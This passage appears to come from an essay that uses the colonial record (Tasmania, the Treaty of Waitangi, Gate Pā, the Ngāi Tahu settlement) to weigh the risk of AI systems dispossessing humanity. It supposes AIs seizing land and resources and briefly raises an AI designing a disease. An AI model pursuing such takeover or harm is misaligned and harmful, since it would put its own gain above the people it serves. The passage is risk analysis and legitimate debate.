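AIs would also be made by humans and trained on human writing. No colonised people had the chance to design its colonisers, so this should be a large advantage if developers can use it well. Assadi says that most leading models seem to have values much closer to his own than the average person's. But human writing includes plenty of arguments for conquest. Filan suggested that an AI trained to care a lot about humans might be more likely to end up hating them than one with random values. Assadi found this plausible but doubted it, partly because he thought alignment was working.

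The colonial record is too favourable a guide to AI because some colonisers needed local labour. Indian farmers and Mexican villagers kept land partly because the colonisers wanted what those farmers and villagers could produce. In Tasmania the colonisers had other workers, and Aboriginal people kept almost nothing. AIs that could do all the work themselves would be more like the Tasmanian colonists.

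The colonial record may overstate the risk from AI in one respect, because disease helped the colonists. Without it, American peoples could have fought for longer and used more of their land, so AIs that had no such help might find humans harder to dispossess. This is less reassuring if an AI could design a disease.

The effect of ideology is harder to judge. Assadi blames some of the worst expropriations on racism, and an AI that did not hate humans would have no reason to ruin them at a loss to itself. But moral beliefs also restrained colonisers. British humanitarians appalled by what had happened in other colonies helped bring about the Treaty of Waitangi. An AI that cared only about its own gain would have neither the settlers' prejudices nor the humanitarians' moral concerns.

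Finally, colonisers and colonised had comparable minds, so the weaker side could learn from the stronger. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 Māori in trenches and bunkers survived a heavy bombardment and drove back a British force of some 1,700. Māori also learned to use the settlers' law. Ngāi Tahu, who had sold most of the South Island in the 1840s and 1850s, won a settlement in 1998 for the reserves they had never received. Humans might have much less success learning from AIs. If AIs became far more intelligent than people and kept improving, humans could study their methods for decades and still fall further behind.
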